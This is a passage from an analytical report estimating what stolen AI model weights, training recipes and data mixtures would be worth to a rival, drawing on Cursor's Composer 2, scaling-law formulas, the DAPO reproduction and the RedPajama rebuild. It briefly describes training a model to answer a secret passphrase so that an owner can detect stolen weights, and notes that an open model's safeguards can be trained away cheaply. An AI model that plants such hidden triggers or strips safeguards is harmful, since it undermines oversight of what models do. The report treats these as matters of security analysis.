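Cursor is the best-documented case. It sells a coding tool that competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, but it also depends on their models. In March 2026 it released its own model, Composer 2. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose Kimi K2.5 as the base after comparing several models on coding knowledge, how well they tracked a program's state, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how much they would cost to run.

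The team then continued pretraining on a large dataset made up mostly of code. To test the value of this step, it gave versions of a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family a small, medium or large amount of extra pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that got better at predicting code also earned higher rewards. The team trained Composer 2 itself with reinforcement learning in copies of real Cursor sessions. The finished model scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests repairs to software in several programming languages. The report describes these results as comparable to the best systems' scores.

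Its successor, Composer 2.5, uses the same base. Cursor attributes 85 percent of the model's computing to its own additional training, so starting from Moonshot's base saved it the other 15 percent. That figure leaves out Moonshot's experiments and the time Cursor would have needed to build its own base. A thief with the same ambitions would still have to pay for the additional training, and would also need researchers, coding tasks and a product through which to sell the result.

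Simpler products cost less to run. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises a congressional investigation, which found that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Even if each interaction took 20,000 tokens and the model cost as much to run as K3 on reserved chips, the bill would be about $370 a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, the food delivery company, had paid a Chinese developer. Free weights can evidently save money for a company that doesn't sell AI, but such a company would have little reason to steal a closed model when an open one is good enough.

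These companies chose their models openly, or could have, but a thief has to hide where its model came from. The evidence on how hard that is is mixed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. But when Cursor tried to avoid disclosing the model beneath its Composer 2, it failed within days. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Moonshot employees examined Composer 2 and exposed the connection. Cursor was criticised but could keep selling the model because it had a commercial licence through Fireworks, a hosting company, whereas a thief could lose the whole product.

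An owner can also prepare a test in advance. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, which the owner could later try on a suspicious product. The test works only if the owner can query the model, so it would do little against a thief that used the weights privately. Further training might also weaken the response.

Someone who stole a closed model would also have to break in again to get the next version, whereas users of K3 could move to K3.1 Pro a few months later. The thief couldn't ask the owner to fix faults, or hire outside hosts without explaining what the file was.

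In one respect, a thief might earn more from a stolen closed model than companies can earn from open weights. Every competitor can download K3, so none can charge much for access to it alone. If a single thief stole a closed model, only the thief and the owner would have it, and it might be better than any free model.

Cursor may not rely on Moonshot's weights for long. It and SpaceX, which bought the company in August, are training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much computing. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Cursor has also told Congress it will explore phasing out Chinese weights because of geopolitical risk. Moonshot's weights let Cursor sell a competitive model while it gathered the means to build its own, and a thief might use stolen weights in the same way.

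### Building a successor

Banerjee expects that a competitor trying to build the next model would learn the architecture from the stolen file, but little else about how its owner made it. The Composer report describes two training choices that would stay hidden. Cursor's team removed a term from a standard reinforcement-learning formula because it biased the length of answers. It also rejected a common way of estimating how far the model had drifted from its starting point, because the estimates became very unreliable when the drift was large. Both choices affected the final weights, but many other processes could have produced the same weights, so nobody could work back from them to the formula. The learning rate, the order of the stages and the failed experiments are equally hard to recover.

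Banerjee thinks a thief could extract some of the owner's methods by asking the model about them, if the owner trained it on internal company documents. A commenter on his article doubts that today's leading models were trained on such documents. Researchers can also recover fragments of training data from some models, but these are not enough to reconstruct the training recipe.

The stolen model is more useful as a source of new training data. Ord describes how a developer can have a model attempt many proofs or programs, keep the ones that pass a check and add them to the next model's training data. He suggests that a model could also draft and edit essays, or remove poor documents from an existing collection. A competitor would need chips to generate the material, programs to check it and staff who could tell whether it improved the next model.

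Paying customers can collect a model's answers too, which limits what theft adds. At Umans' price, a trillion tokens of K3's output would cost $15 million. Someone with the weights pays only for chips and does not risk the owner noticing the traffic and closing the account. The weights also give the exact probability of every possible next token, which is more informative than the one token in an answer. Cursor used such probabilities when it trained extra layers to help Composer 2 produce text faster.

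A competitor could also use the stolen model to do some of its research, including writing code, running experiments and analysing results. This would help most when no comparable model is for sale.

### Models that nobody can buy

Developers use some models internally before releasing them, and may never release others. A competitor cannot rent an equivalent to these models, and the best open model may be much less capable. Because stolen weights are worth less when a good substitute is available, the weights of unreleased models are the most likely to be worth stealing.

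Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that makes AI research five times as fast. A thief could run it internally and gain the same speed, making it much easier for a country that was behind to overtake the leader. He thinks an unreleased model that did nothing for research might not be worth stealing. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

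A thief might not get the full benefit, because research also needs compute for experiments. Suppose a ten-month project consists of five months of work that the model can do and five months of waiting for experiments to finish. If the model does its work in one month instead of five, the project still takes six months. The owner, with more chips, could run its experiments in parallel and finish sooner. The thief would also have to take chips away from its experiments to run the model.

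An owner can usually respond to a thief by releasing the model at a lower price, but that may not always be possible. The House committee's report mentions Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer considered it too dangerous for general release. Such an owner could not undercut a thief without reversing its safety decision. Stolen weights would also be free of any limits the owner imposes through its service, such as blocking suspicious accounts, and the committee estimates that removing an open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

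Even a withheld model can lose its lead quickly. According to the committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that a new open model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. That was five months after the decision to withhold Mythos. A thief who stole its weights in the spring would have had an advantage in that skill only until the autumn, when anyone could download a substitute.

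## How much would a leaked training recipe save?

A stolen recipe lets a rival with the chips and data train its own models and keep improving them, while stolen weights give it only one model. By the estimate above, a recipe for OpenAI's 2024 models could save up to $4.5 billion, or $1.7 billion for a follower that experiments as sparingly as MiniMax. But researchers have published much of what those experiments would show, and a rival can find some of the rest cheaply with small trials, so the leak saves only the cost of learning what remains.

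### What a recipe contains

The Olmo 3 release shows what a complete recipe has to cover:

| Stage | What the recipe specifies | Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Architecture, learning rate, batch size, when to stop | 5.5 trillion tokens; three layers in four look back only 4,096 tokens |
| Midtraining | Specialised material, how to combine runs | Two runs of 100 billion tokens each, merged into one model |
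| Long documents | Lengths, duration | 100 billion tokens, to handle inputs of about 65,000 |
| Worked examples | Which examples, learning rate | Four learning rates tried side by side |
| Better and worse answers | Which pairs, learning rate | Another search over learning rates |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems, rewards, algorithm, length limits | About 5 days, then 21 more on the best run |

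Some of a training recipe is easy to find out. Papers describe most common architectures, and published formulas suggest learning rates and batch sizes for pretraining. Post-training is harder to guess. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is less developed, so they had to run several experiments to find good settings for their base model.

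A recipe also includes a way to tell whether an experiment worked. Very small models do no better than chance on many tests of mathematics and code, so their scores on those tests don't show whether a change helped. The Olmo team instead measured how much probability its small models gave to the correct answer, which can rise long before a model starts answering correctly. This let the team make decisions about data using models of at most 1 billion parameters. A rival without such a measure could run the same trials and learn little from them.

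### Predicting settings from small models

Nobody can yet calculate the best learning rate from theory alone. If the rate is too high, training can break down, and if it is too low, progress is slow. The best value depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. Trying many combinations of settings is affordable only for small models. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 120 models from scratch to map the learning rates and batch sizes for one model size and one amount of data. Pretraining Olmo 3's larger model took about 977,000 chip-hours, or roughly $2 million at $2 an hour. Doing that 120 times would cost more than $230 million.

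Developers therefore search at small scale and extrapolate. Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese developer StepFun, trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in all. This took nearly 1 million hours on H800 chips, which they value at more than $1 million. They then fitted two formulas to the best settings, and called the result Step Law:

*Learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307*

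*Batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571*

N is the number of parameters, not counting those that only represent the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the first formula, 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307, gives a learning rate of about 0.0016, and the second gives a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. If the developer doubles the size of the model, the learning rate should fall by 39 percent. If it doubles the data instead, the learning rate should rise by 24 percent and the batch should grow by 49 percent.

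Li and colleagues held back this size of model to test their formula. The settings it predicted gave a loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, within 0.09 percent of the best they found by exhaustive search. With an earlier formula from DeepSeek, the gap was 0.93 percent. Li and colleagues also found that the loss changes little near the best settings, so a rival doesn't need to match a leader's settings exactly.

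The formulas are less certain for large models, because the experiments stopped at 1 billion parameters. Olmo 3's settings show how far practice can differ:

| | Step Law | Olmo team's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, learning rate | 0.0014 | 0.0003 |
| 7 billion parameters, batch | 11 million tokens | 4 million tokens |
| 32 billion parameters, learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| 32 billion parameters, batch | 11 million tokens | 8 million tokens |

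The formula's learning rate is fairly close to the one the Olmo team used for the larger model, but almost five times the team's rate for the smaller one. Part of the gap may come from how each team lowers the rate during training. The Olmo team aimed to end at a tenth of the peak, while Li and colleagues end at a fixed, very low value and report that tying the final rate to the peak favours lower peaks. A rival could not tell from the formula alone which rate suits its own model, whereas a leaked recipe would at least contain settings that had worked in a full run.

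Another method, called μP, is to design the model so that the best learning rate hardly changes as its layers get wider. In its best-known result, settings found on a model of about 40 million parameters carried over to one of 6.7 billion, and the search added roughly 7 percent to the computing (*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, 2026). At that rate, a search for a $350 million run like GPT-4.5's would cost about $25 million. Li and colleagues point out that μP needs changes to the model's design and doesn't predict the batch size.

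StepFun spent more than $1 million on Step Law, but a competitor can now use it for free. Stealing another developer's private version would save only what the public version's remaining errors would cost. Those errors are slight on a small model, but they could waste a whole training run on a very large one, so the private version could still be worth millions of dollars.

### Searching for a reinforcement-learning recipe

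Reinforcement learning has more settings and fewer reliable formulas. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of Nvidia GB200 chip time for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looking for a recipe that keeps working as training gets longer. That chip time would cost about $1.2 million at an assumed $3 an hour.

They began with trials of 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours on a model of 8 billion parameters, changing one design choice at a time. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then put each choice back to its old setting in turn and trained again for 16,000 chip-hours. To predict how a run would go on, they fitted a curve to its early results:

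*Score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ computing used)^steepness)*

The ceiling is the score that training approaches but never passes, and the midpoint is the amount of computing needed to reach half the possible gain. Under this formula, the recipe that leads in a short trial can fall behind with more training. Take two invented recipes that both start at 0.20 with a steepness of 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.52 and a midpoint of 1,000 chip-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.61 and a midpoint of 2,500. The first leads by 0.36 to 0.32 after 1,000 chip-hours, but the second leads by 0.60 to 0.52 after 100,000.

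Khatri and colleagues saw the same thing in practice. Small batches did better early in training, but larger ones overtook them. Letting the model write longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the final score. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and closely predicted the results over the next 50,000.

It is less clear whether such curves can locate a true ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two formulas to scores from reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model: the curve with a ceiling and a simpler one that rises steadily with the logarithm of computing. Both fitted well. A developer that has trained for much longer knows which formula held, and a thief would learn this without paying for the run.

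Khatri and colleagues built ScaleRL entirely from methods in earlier work, much of it by companies such as MiniMax. Their contribution was to find out which methods work together, so it is hard to value any one method alone. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing this change from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but a larger model did worse. A competitor that learned only this change might gain a great deal or nothing, depending on the rest of its own recipe.

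### What missing details are worth

DeepSeek described its reinforcement-learning method in January 2025 but left out many of the details. Two months later, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported an attempt by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University to reproduce the results. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, a free model that DeepSeek had used in one of its experiments. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, DeepSeek's version scored 47 percent and the team's plain reimplementation scored 30 percent.

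The plain version used DeepSeek's published algorithm, GRPO. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm makes the better-than-average answers more probable and the others less so. Yu and colleagues then added five changes, one after another:

| Version | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 | +2 |
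| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 | +3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | +1 |
| Replace problems the model always or never solves | 50 | +8 |

Each change fixes a specific fault. The plain method penalized answers that were cut off at the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. It also limited how fast a token's probability could grow, normally to 20 percent in one update, so a token with a 1 percent chance could only reach 1.2 percent, and the model soon stopped producing anything unusual. Yu and colleagues raised the limit to 28 percent for increases. The last change deals with problems the model can't learn from. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, none is better than average and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

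The final version beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. So the missing details were worth about 17 points to anyone who had only DeepSeek's paper, but a capable team made up for them in only two months, possibly with different solutions from DeepSeek's. After Yu and colleagues published their code and data, DeepSeek's unpublished details were worth little to a rival working at this scale.

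The gain from each change depends on the order in which the changes were made, so the last change might have added more or less than eight points if it had come first. All the scores also come from one competition and one base model.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and the University of Edinburgh, tested more directly how much a description of a method helps. It used the records of a public contest to train a small model, GPT-2, to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 between June 2024 and May 2025. The researchers gave AI agents the code behind one record and asked them to match the next, and repeated this for 19 records. Some agents got no help, and others got hints about what the human contestants had changed.

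The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovered. If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9.2, it recovered 40 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall. The ranges below cover five ways of organising its search:

| Hint | Speedup recovered |
|---|---|
| None | Under 20% |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program) | 40–43% |
| Description in prose | 16–26% |
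| Short paper | 12–25% |
| Pseudocode and prose | 27–38% |
| All three | 24–46% |

An outline of the code helped o3-mini about twice as much as an explanation in words, and adding the explanations to the outline usually made the result worse. DeepSeek-R1 did badly with any single hint, often worse than with none, but recovered up to 41 percent with all three. If human engineers are like these agents, leaked code is worth considerably more than an overheard conversation about the same idea.

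Errors also built up when an agent worked from its own earlier results. When o3-mini started from the first record and had every hint, it recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, 20 percent of the second and none of the third. A rival that pieces a long recipe together from fragments could have the same problem, because each step depends on the previous ones having worked.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are much better at research. Engineers at a competing developer would also understand a hint better than o3-mini did, so the absolute scores understate what a competitor would get from a leak today.

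### Following a complete recipe

Olmo 3 is the closest public equivalent to a full leak, but a team that wants to repeat the work still has to pay for the training run. Ettinger and colleagues report that training and testing the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. Extending the reinforcement learning to make Olmo 3.1 took another 21 days on 224 chips, or about $230,000.

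The recipe removes some of this expense. To choose a learning rate for the stage that uses worked examples, the team ran four candidates for 36 hours on 256 chips each. Someone who knew the best one would run only that and save about $55,000, or 2 percent of the total. The code saves more, because the team's engineering made reinforcement learning about four times as fast. Without it, the Olmo 3.1 extension might have cost about $900,000.

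A competitor with the recipe would still have other expenses. At its normal speed of 1,960 tokens a second per chip, the Olmo 3 cluster would have needed 780,000 chip-hours for the first stage of pretraining, but it used about 977,000 because of crashes and other engineering problems. A competitor would have its own crashes on its own cluster. It would also have to search for post-training settings again if it changed the base model, which it would have to do to get something better than a copy of Olmo 3.

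The larger saving comes from skipping the experiments before the final run. The $2.75 million excludes the work on smaller models that produced the recipe, and the Allen Institute gives that work away too. A similar recipe stolen from a company would therefore be worth almost nothing to a competitor content with a model of this quality. That competitor could also skip training altogether and download Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which is free and slightly better on many tests.

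### Gains that appear only at scale

Small trials and public recipes may miss the most valuable methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that many improvements in training help large models far more than small ones. The two main examples are the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. For developers training the largest models, the paper estimates that such advances have increased efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands. Smaller developers have gained far less from them, closer to what they gained from better chips.

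*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding and expresses it with two simple models. In both, C is the capability of an AI system, A is the quality of the developer's algorithms and T is its training computing. The usual assumption is:

*C = A × T*

The paper's extreme alternative is:

*C = min(A, T) × T*

Under the alternative formula, better algorithms help only as far as the developer has the computing to use them. Suppose a leader has A = 100 and T = 100, and a small rival has 10 of each. The rival's capability is 100 under either formula. If it steals the leader's algorithms, its capability rises to 1,000 under the usual formula but stays at 100 under the alternative, because its computing is still 10. In that case, the stolen recipe is worth nothing until the rival buys more chips.

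The same finding makes a leak more valuable to a rival that already has the chips. If a method's benefit appears only in large runs, small experiments won't reveal it. Without the leak, the rival would have to run several large experiments, each perhaps costing millions of dollars. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limited computing power holds back the discovery of such methods as well as their use.

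Three things weaken the objection. First, some methods carry over from small models to large ones. Contestants in the GPT-2 contest invented Muon, an algorithm for adjusting the weights, on a model of 124 million parameters, and Zhao and colleagues report that later work showed benefits in much larger models. Second, developers can use techniques such as ScaleRL's curves to predict which method will eventually pull ahead, without finishing an expensive run. Third, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the pattern may have arisen partly because developers were building ever larger models and so looked for algorithms that suited them. A small rival might find methods that suit its own computing budget, and these could serve it better than a leader's recipe.

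A recipe can also be too tailored to one company to be much use elsewhere. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that some improvements may be specific to a firm's combination of models, hardware and the software around its agents. A rival with different chips would have to adapt and retest these methods.

### When AI systems choose the experiments

The cost of rediscovering a recipe also depends on how many experiments it takes, and AI systems have become good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability with eight research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or training a small language model. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code in every test. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100.

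Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks with the same coding agent and budgets, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard. If the expert needed 20 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model counted as twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this figure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

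If the result applied to a whole research programme, the $1.7 billion that a follower might spend on experiments and other preparation would fall to about $740 million, and the most that a stolen recipe could save would also fall. A competitor doesn't need its own advanced model to cut its spending this way, since it can pay for access to one.

The saving on staff looks even larger. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Chip time cost no more than $100 in either case, so nearly all of the difference is labour. But Anthropic, a leading developer, spent more on research computing in 2025 than on staff and all its other non-computing costs combined, so cheaper researchers would reduce its costs by much less than thirtyfold.

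The tasks were also easier than the research that produces a leading model, because each fitted on one chip and had a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who could see their scores. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. They also found that the models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

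The models did well by tuning and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent one either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposed ideas and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the field but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

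AI systems therefore reduce the value of some parts of a recipe more than others. A competitor can increasingly use a model to find a good learning rate or the right combination of published techniques, so a leak of these saves less each year. A leak that reveals a new method, with evidence that it works in a large run, would still save the competitor work that a model can't easily do. But the owner can use the same systems to improve its recipe, and the faster it does so, the sooner the stolen version will be out of date.

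## What is a data mixture worth without the data?

A leaked mixture saves a rival only the work of choosing proportions. Its value depends on how much work the rival would need to choose good ones itself, and on whether the owner's proportions suit the rival's data.

### Choosing the proportions

Without doing any research, a developer can default to training on each source in proportion to its size, known as the natural mixture, or to giving every source an equal share. For a long time, developers who wanted something better tried a few mixtures and kept the best.

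DoReMi (2023) was an early method for choosing a data mixture automatically. It adjusts the mixture while a small model trains, so it needs only one or two trial runs, according to *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Olmo 3's mixture. Many newer methods instead train a batch of small models, each on a different fixed mixture, and fit a curve to the results.

Chen and colleagues use models of 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens. They test every model on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, and measure how much probability it gives to the correct answers. For each task, they then fit this formula:

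*Loss = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + a₃p₃ + …)*

Each p is a source's share of the training text, and the fitting process finds c and the a's. If a source's a is low or negative, that source helps with the task. A program then searches for the shares with the lowest predicted loss, averaged over all the tasks. Because the fitted curves are imperfect, it also applies a small penalty for differing from the natural mixture. The last step is to train a larger model, in this case with 1 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of the chosen mixture to check that it works.

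The method relies on small models ranking mixtures in the same order as large ones. The rank correlation between the 30-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models was about 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It fell to 0.73 when the small models had 1 million parameters. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. Chen and colleagues recommend at least three trials per source, plus three more, so 64 sources would need 195 trials.

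### A three-source example

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, work done largely at Apple, use a formula that also covers the size of the model and the amount of training:

*Loss = E + 1 ÷ (C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + C₃h₃^γ₃) + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β*

Here h is a source's share, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in Step Law. C reflects how useful a source is for the text the developer cares about, and γ reflects how quickly more of the same source stops helping. Only the second term contains the shares, so under this formula the same mixture is best for a model of any size.

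Suppose a developer wants a model that is good at technical writing, and has web pages, code and scientific papers to train it on. It trains ten small models of equal size on different mixtures, and a program finds the values that best reproduce the ten losses. In this invented case, C comes out as 2 for web pages, 2 for code and 1 for papers, γ is 0.5 for all three, and the terms without shares add up to 2.0. The formula becomes:

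*Loss = 2.0 + 1 ÷ (2√web + 2√code + √papers)*

When every γ is 0.5, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the C values, here 4 to 4 to 1. The square roots then add up to 3, and the predicted loss is 2.333:

| Mixture | Web | Code | Papers | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 90% | 7% | 3% | 2.385 |
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.346 |
| Roughly right | 50% | 40% | 10% | 2.334 |
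| Best | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 2.333 |

A roughly right mixture gets 99 percent of the possible improvement over the natural one. Loss changes very little near the best mixture, just as it does near the best learning rate, so a rival who overheard "about half web, nearly as much code" would gain almost as much as one who stole the exact proportions.

### What the search costs and what it gains

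Shukor and colleagues tested their method with seven sources. They fitted the formula to small models and then trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each. They chose one mixture to minimise the average loss across the seven sources, and another to minimise the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality collection of example answers:

| Mixture | CORE (a set of general tests) | MMLU (multiple-choice exams) |
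|---|---|---|
| Natural | 52 | 25 |
| Equal | 53 | 30 |
| Best for the seven sources | 56 | 32 |
| Best for OpenHermes | 58 | 37 |

Guessing would score 25 on MMLU, so the model trained on the natural mixture did no measurably better than chance. The mixture hardly mattered on some other tests. For example, all four models scored 65 on Winogrande, a test of common sense.

The search took about 2.5 × 10²² operations, four times as many as training one of the 7-billion-parameter models. It would cost about $56,000 at 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. A competitor could spend less, because Shukor and colleagues used as many as 60 mixtures for a single model size but later found that about 10 are enough for three or four data sources and about 20 for six or eight.

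Chen and colleagues' search was cheaper still, even though they ended up with 64 sources. They imitated how the Olmo team works, changing the collection of data five times and choosing a new mixture after each change. This took 832 trials, and the final mixture beat the natural one by 12.2 percent on their measure of how well a model predicts correct answers. Each trial needs about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so at the same rate the whole series would cost roughly $1,000. Very small models use chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the efficiency the cost would be only about $10,000.

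A better mixture can be worth much more than it costs to find. With one of the new mixtures, a model matched the natural mixture's 61,000-step result in 20,000 training steps. If a $350 million run like GPT-4.5's gained as much, the better mixture would be worth about $235 million more than the natural one. But a rival wouldn't pay that much for a leaked mixture if it could find an equally good one for a few thousand dollars, or even a few million. Training a thousand trial models, each with 1 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens apiece would cost about $1.3 million. The earlier illustrative figure of $225 million for OpenAI's search is therefore probably far too high for a rival using these methods.

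A leader's mixture could still be worth more than the cost of small trials if the best shares change with scale. Shukor and colleagues also fitted a second formula that allows for this. In their experiments with text and images, it predicted that larger models would benefit from a larger share of text. The mixtures derived from the two formulas were about equally good for models of up to 8 billion parameters, but leading models are hundreds of times larger. A mixture that had worked in a full-sized run would save a rival from checking its own choice with a large trial, which could cost millions of dollars.

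The public methods are also improving. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a newer formula for choosing mixtures. In all four experiments, models trained on its mixtures predicted text better than models trained on mixtures chosen by Shukor and colleagues' formula or three others. A rival may therefore be able to find a better mixture next year than one it steals now.

### A mixture that fits someone else's data

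The best shares depend on how much text a developer has. Suppose a leaked mixture calls for 18 percent code in a run of 10 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion tokens of code. A rival with only 300 billion would have to repeat each file six times. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that up to four passes over the same text do almost no harm, but that more can make a model worse. They therefore cap each source:

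*Largest share = passes allowed × tokens available ÷ tokens in the run*

For this rival, the cap on code is 4 × 0.3 ÷ 10, or 12 percent. The rival must fill the other 6 points with other data, and the leaked table doesn't show which data to use. When Chen and colleagues tightened the cap in their experiments, the share of software-related text fell and the share of literature rose to fill the gap.

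The best mixture also depends on what each source contains. "Web pages, 61 percent" refers to the pages the owner kept after filtering, and a rival with a weaker filter might do better with a smaller share of web pages. The Olmo team repeatedly added, removed and revised datasets during development and had to reconsider the mixture each time.

A rival that holds some of the same sources could keep the leaked mixture's relative shares for those sources and search only for the remaining shares. Chen and colleagues tried this with their own earlier mixtures and got 95 percent of the gain of a full search, using 216 trials instead of 832. At the rate above, however, the trials saved would have cost about $750.

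The names of the sources may be more valuable than the percentages. A program can find the best percentages for the sources it is given, but it can't add a source that nobody thought of including. If the list named an obscure public archive of engineering manuals, for example, a rival could collect it.

### How much the text itself matters

A developer can also improve its corpus by discarding poor pages or rewriting good ones, without changing each source's share. DatologyAI, which prepares training data for other developers, reports that models trained on its synthetic corpus learned up to 7.7 times as fast as models trained on open web text. This is larger than Chen and colleagues' threefold gain from a better mixture, but the results come from different models and starting points, and DatologyAI was advertising its own product.

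Part of the gain from mixing comes from filtering. Chen and colleagues divided their web text into 24 topics and found that trials omitting some topics led to better mixtures. They suggest that the best mixtures exclude topics with little useful content, such as adult material. A finer filter would select individual pages, which a table of shares can't do.

The bigger difference for a thief is that a rival can cheaply repeat a search for proportions but can't cheaply build a better corpus. Two cases from 2023 and 2024 show how far outsiders got when they knew roughly what a developer had trained on but had to build the corpus themselves.

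### LLaMA's published mixture

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, with a paper that listed the share of training each source received. It did not release the data. The RedPajama project, led by the company Together AI, set out to rebuild them. The table compares LLaMA's shares, as quoted by Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, with the text that Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) report collecting in *RedPajama*:

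| Source | LLaMA's share of training | RedPajama's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) | 67% | 878 billion |
| C4 (a filtered set of web pages) | 15% | 175 billion |
| GitHub (code) | 4.5% | 59 billion |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 24 billion |
| Books | 4.5% | 26 billion |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 2.5% | 28 billion |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2% | 20 billion |

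LLaMA's data mixture is 4.5% Wikipedia, so a training run of 1 trillion tokens would use 45 billion tokens of Wikipedia. A developer using RedPajama's data would go through its Wikipedia text almost twice.

Meta had described each source in about a paragraph. Weber and colleagues had to guess the rest, including which Common Crawl snapshots to use and how to build the classifier that removed low-quality pages. They trained their own classifier on pages that Wikipedia cites, and set its threshold so that they kept about as much text as Meta had. They included Books3, one of LLaMA's two book collections, but later took it down because of copyright problems.

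Even so, the rebuilt data appeared only about two months after LLaMA, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. A week later, Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023) reported on a model already in training.

The project's finished 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points below LLaMA's on HELM, a broad set of tests. The data may not be the cause, because Weber and colleagues trained the model on an older supercomputer whose chips didn't support the usual number format, which forced them to use a lower learning rate. The model did about as well as LLaMA on tasks that required writing an answer, and fell behind only on those scored by comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers.

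OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* is a cleaner test. Two researchers at Berkeley trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of RedPajama, using LLaMA's architecture and published settings, so that only the data differed. Their model averaged 0.55 across 21 results, compared with 0.53 for LLaMA. That small lead is doubtful. On one sentence-completion test, LLaMA scored 27 points below their model under one scoring method and a point above it under another, which suggests an error. Without the suspicious result, both models average about 0.54. The researchers left out two tests on which their model did so well that they suspected the answers were in its training data.

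Knowing the mixture was enough for outsiders to match LLaMA's smallest model, but only because anyone could download nearly all of the text. Meta's exact proportions weren't essential, since OpenLM Research later trained a second version of its model on a different mixture and found that it performed better than the first.

### phi's withheld textbooks

Microsoft's phi models relied on text that nobody else had. *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, the technical report on phi-1.5, describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained mainly on synthetic, textbook-style text. According to Weights & Biases' *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Microsoft combined 7 billion tokens from an earlier model's training data with about 20 billion new synthetic tokens generated from prompts on 20,000 topics. The only part written by people was 6 billion tokens of filtered code.

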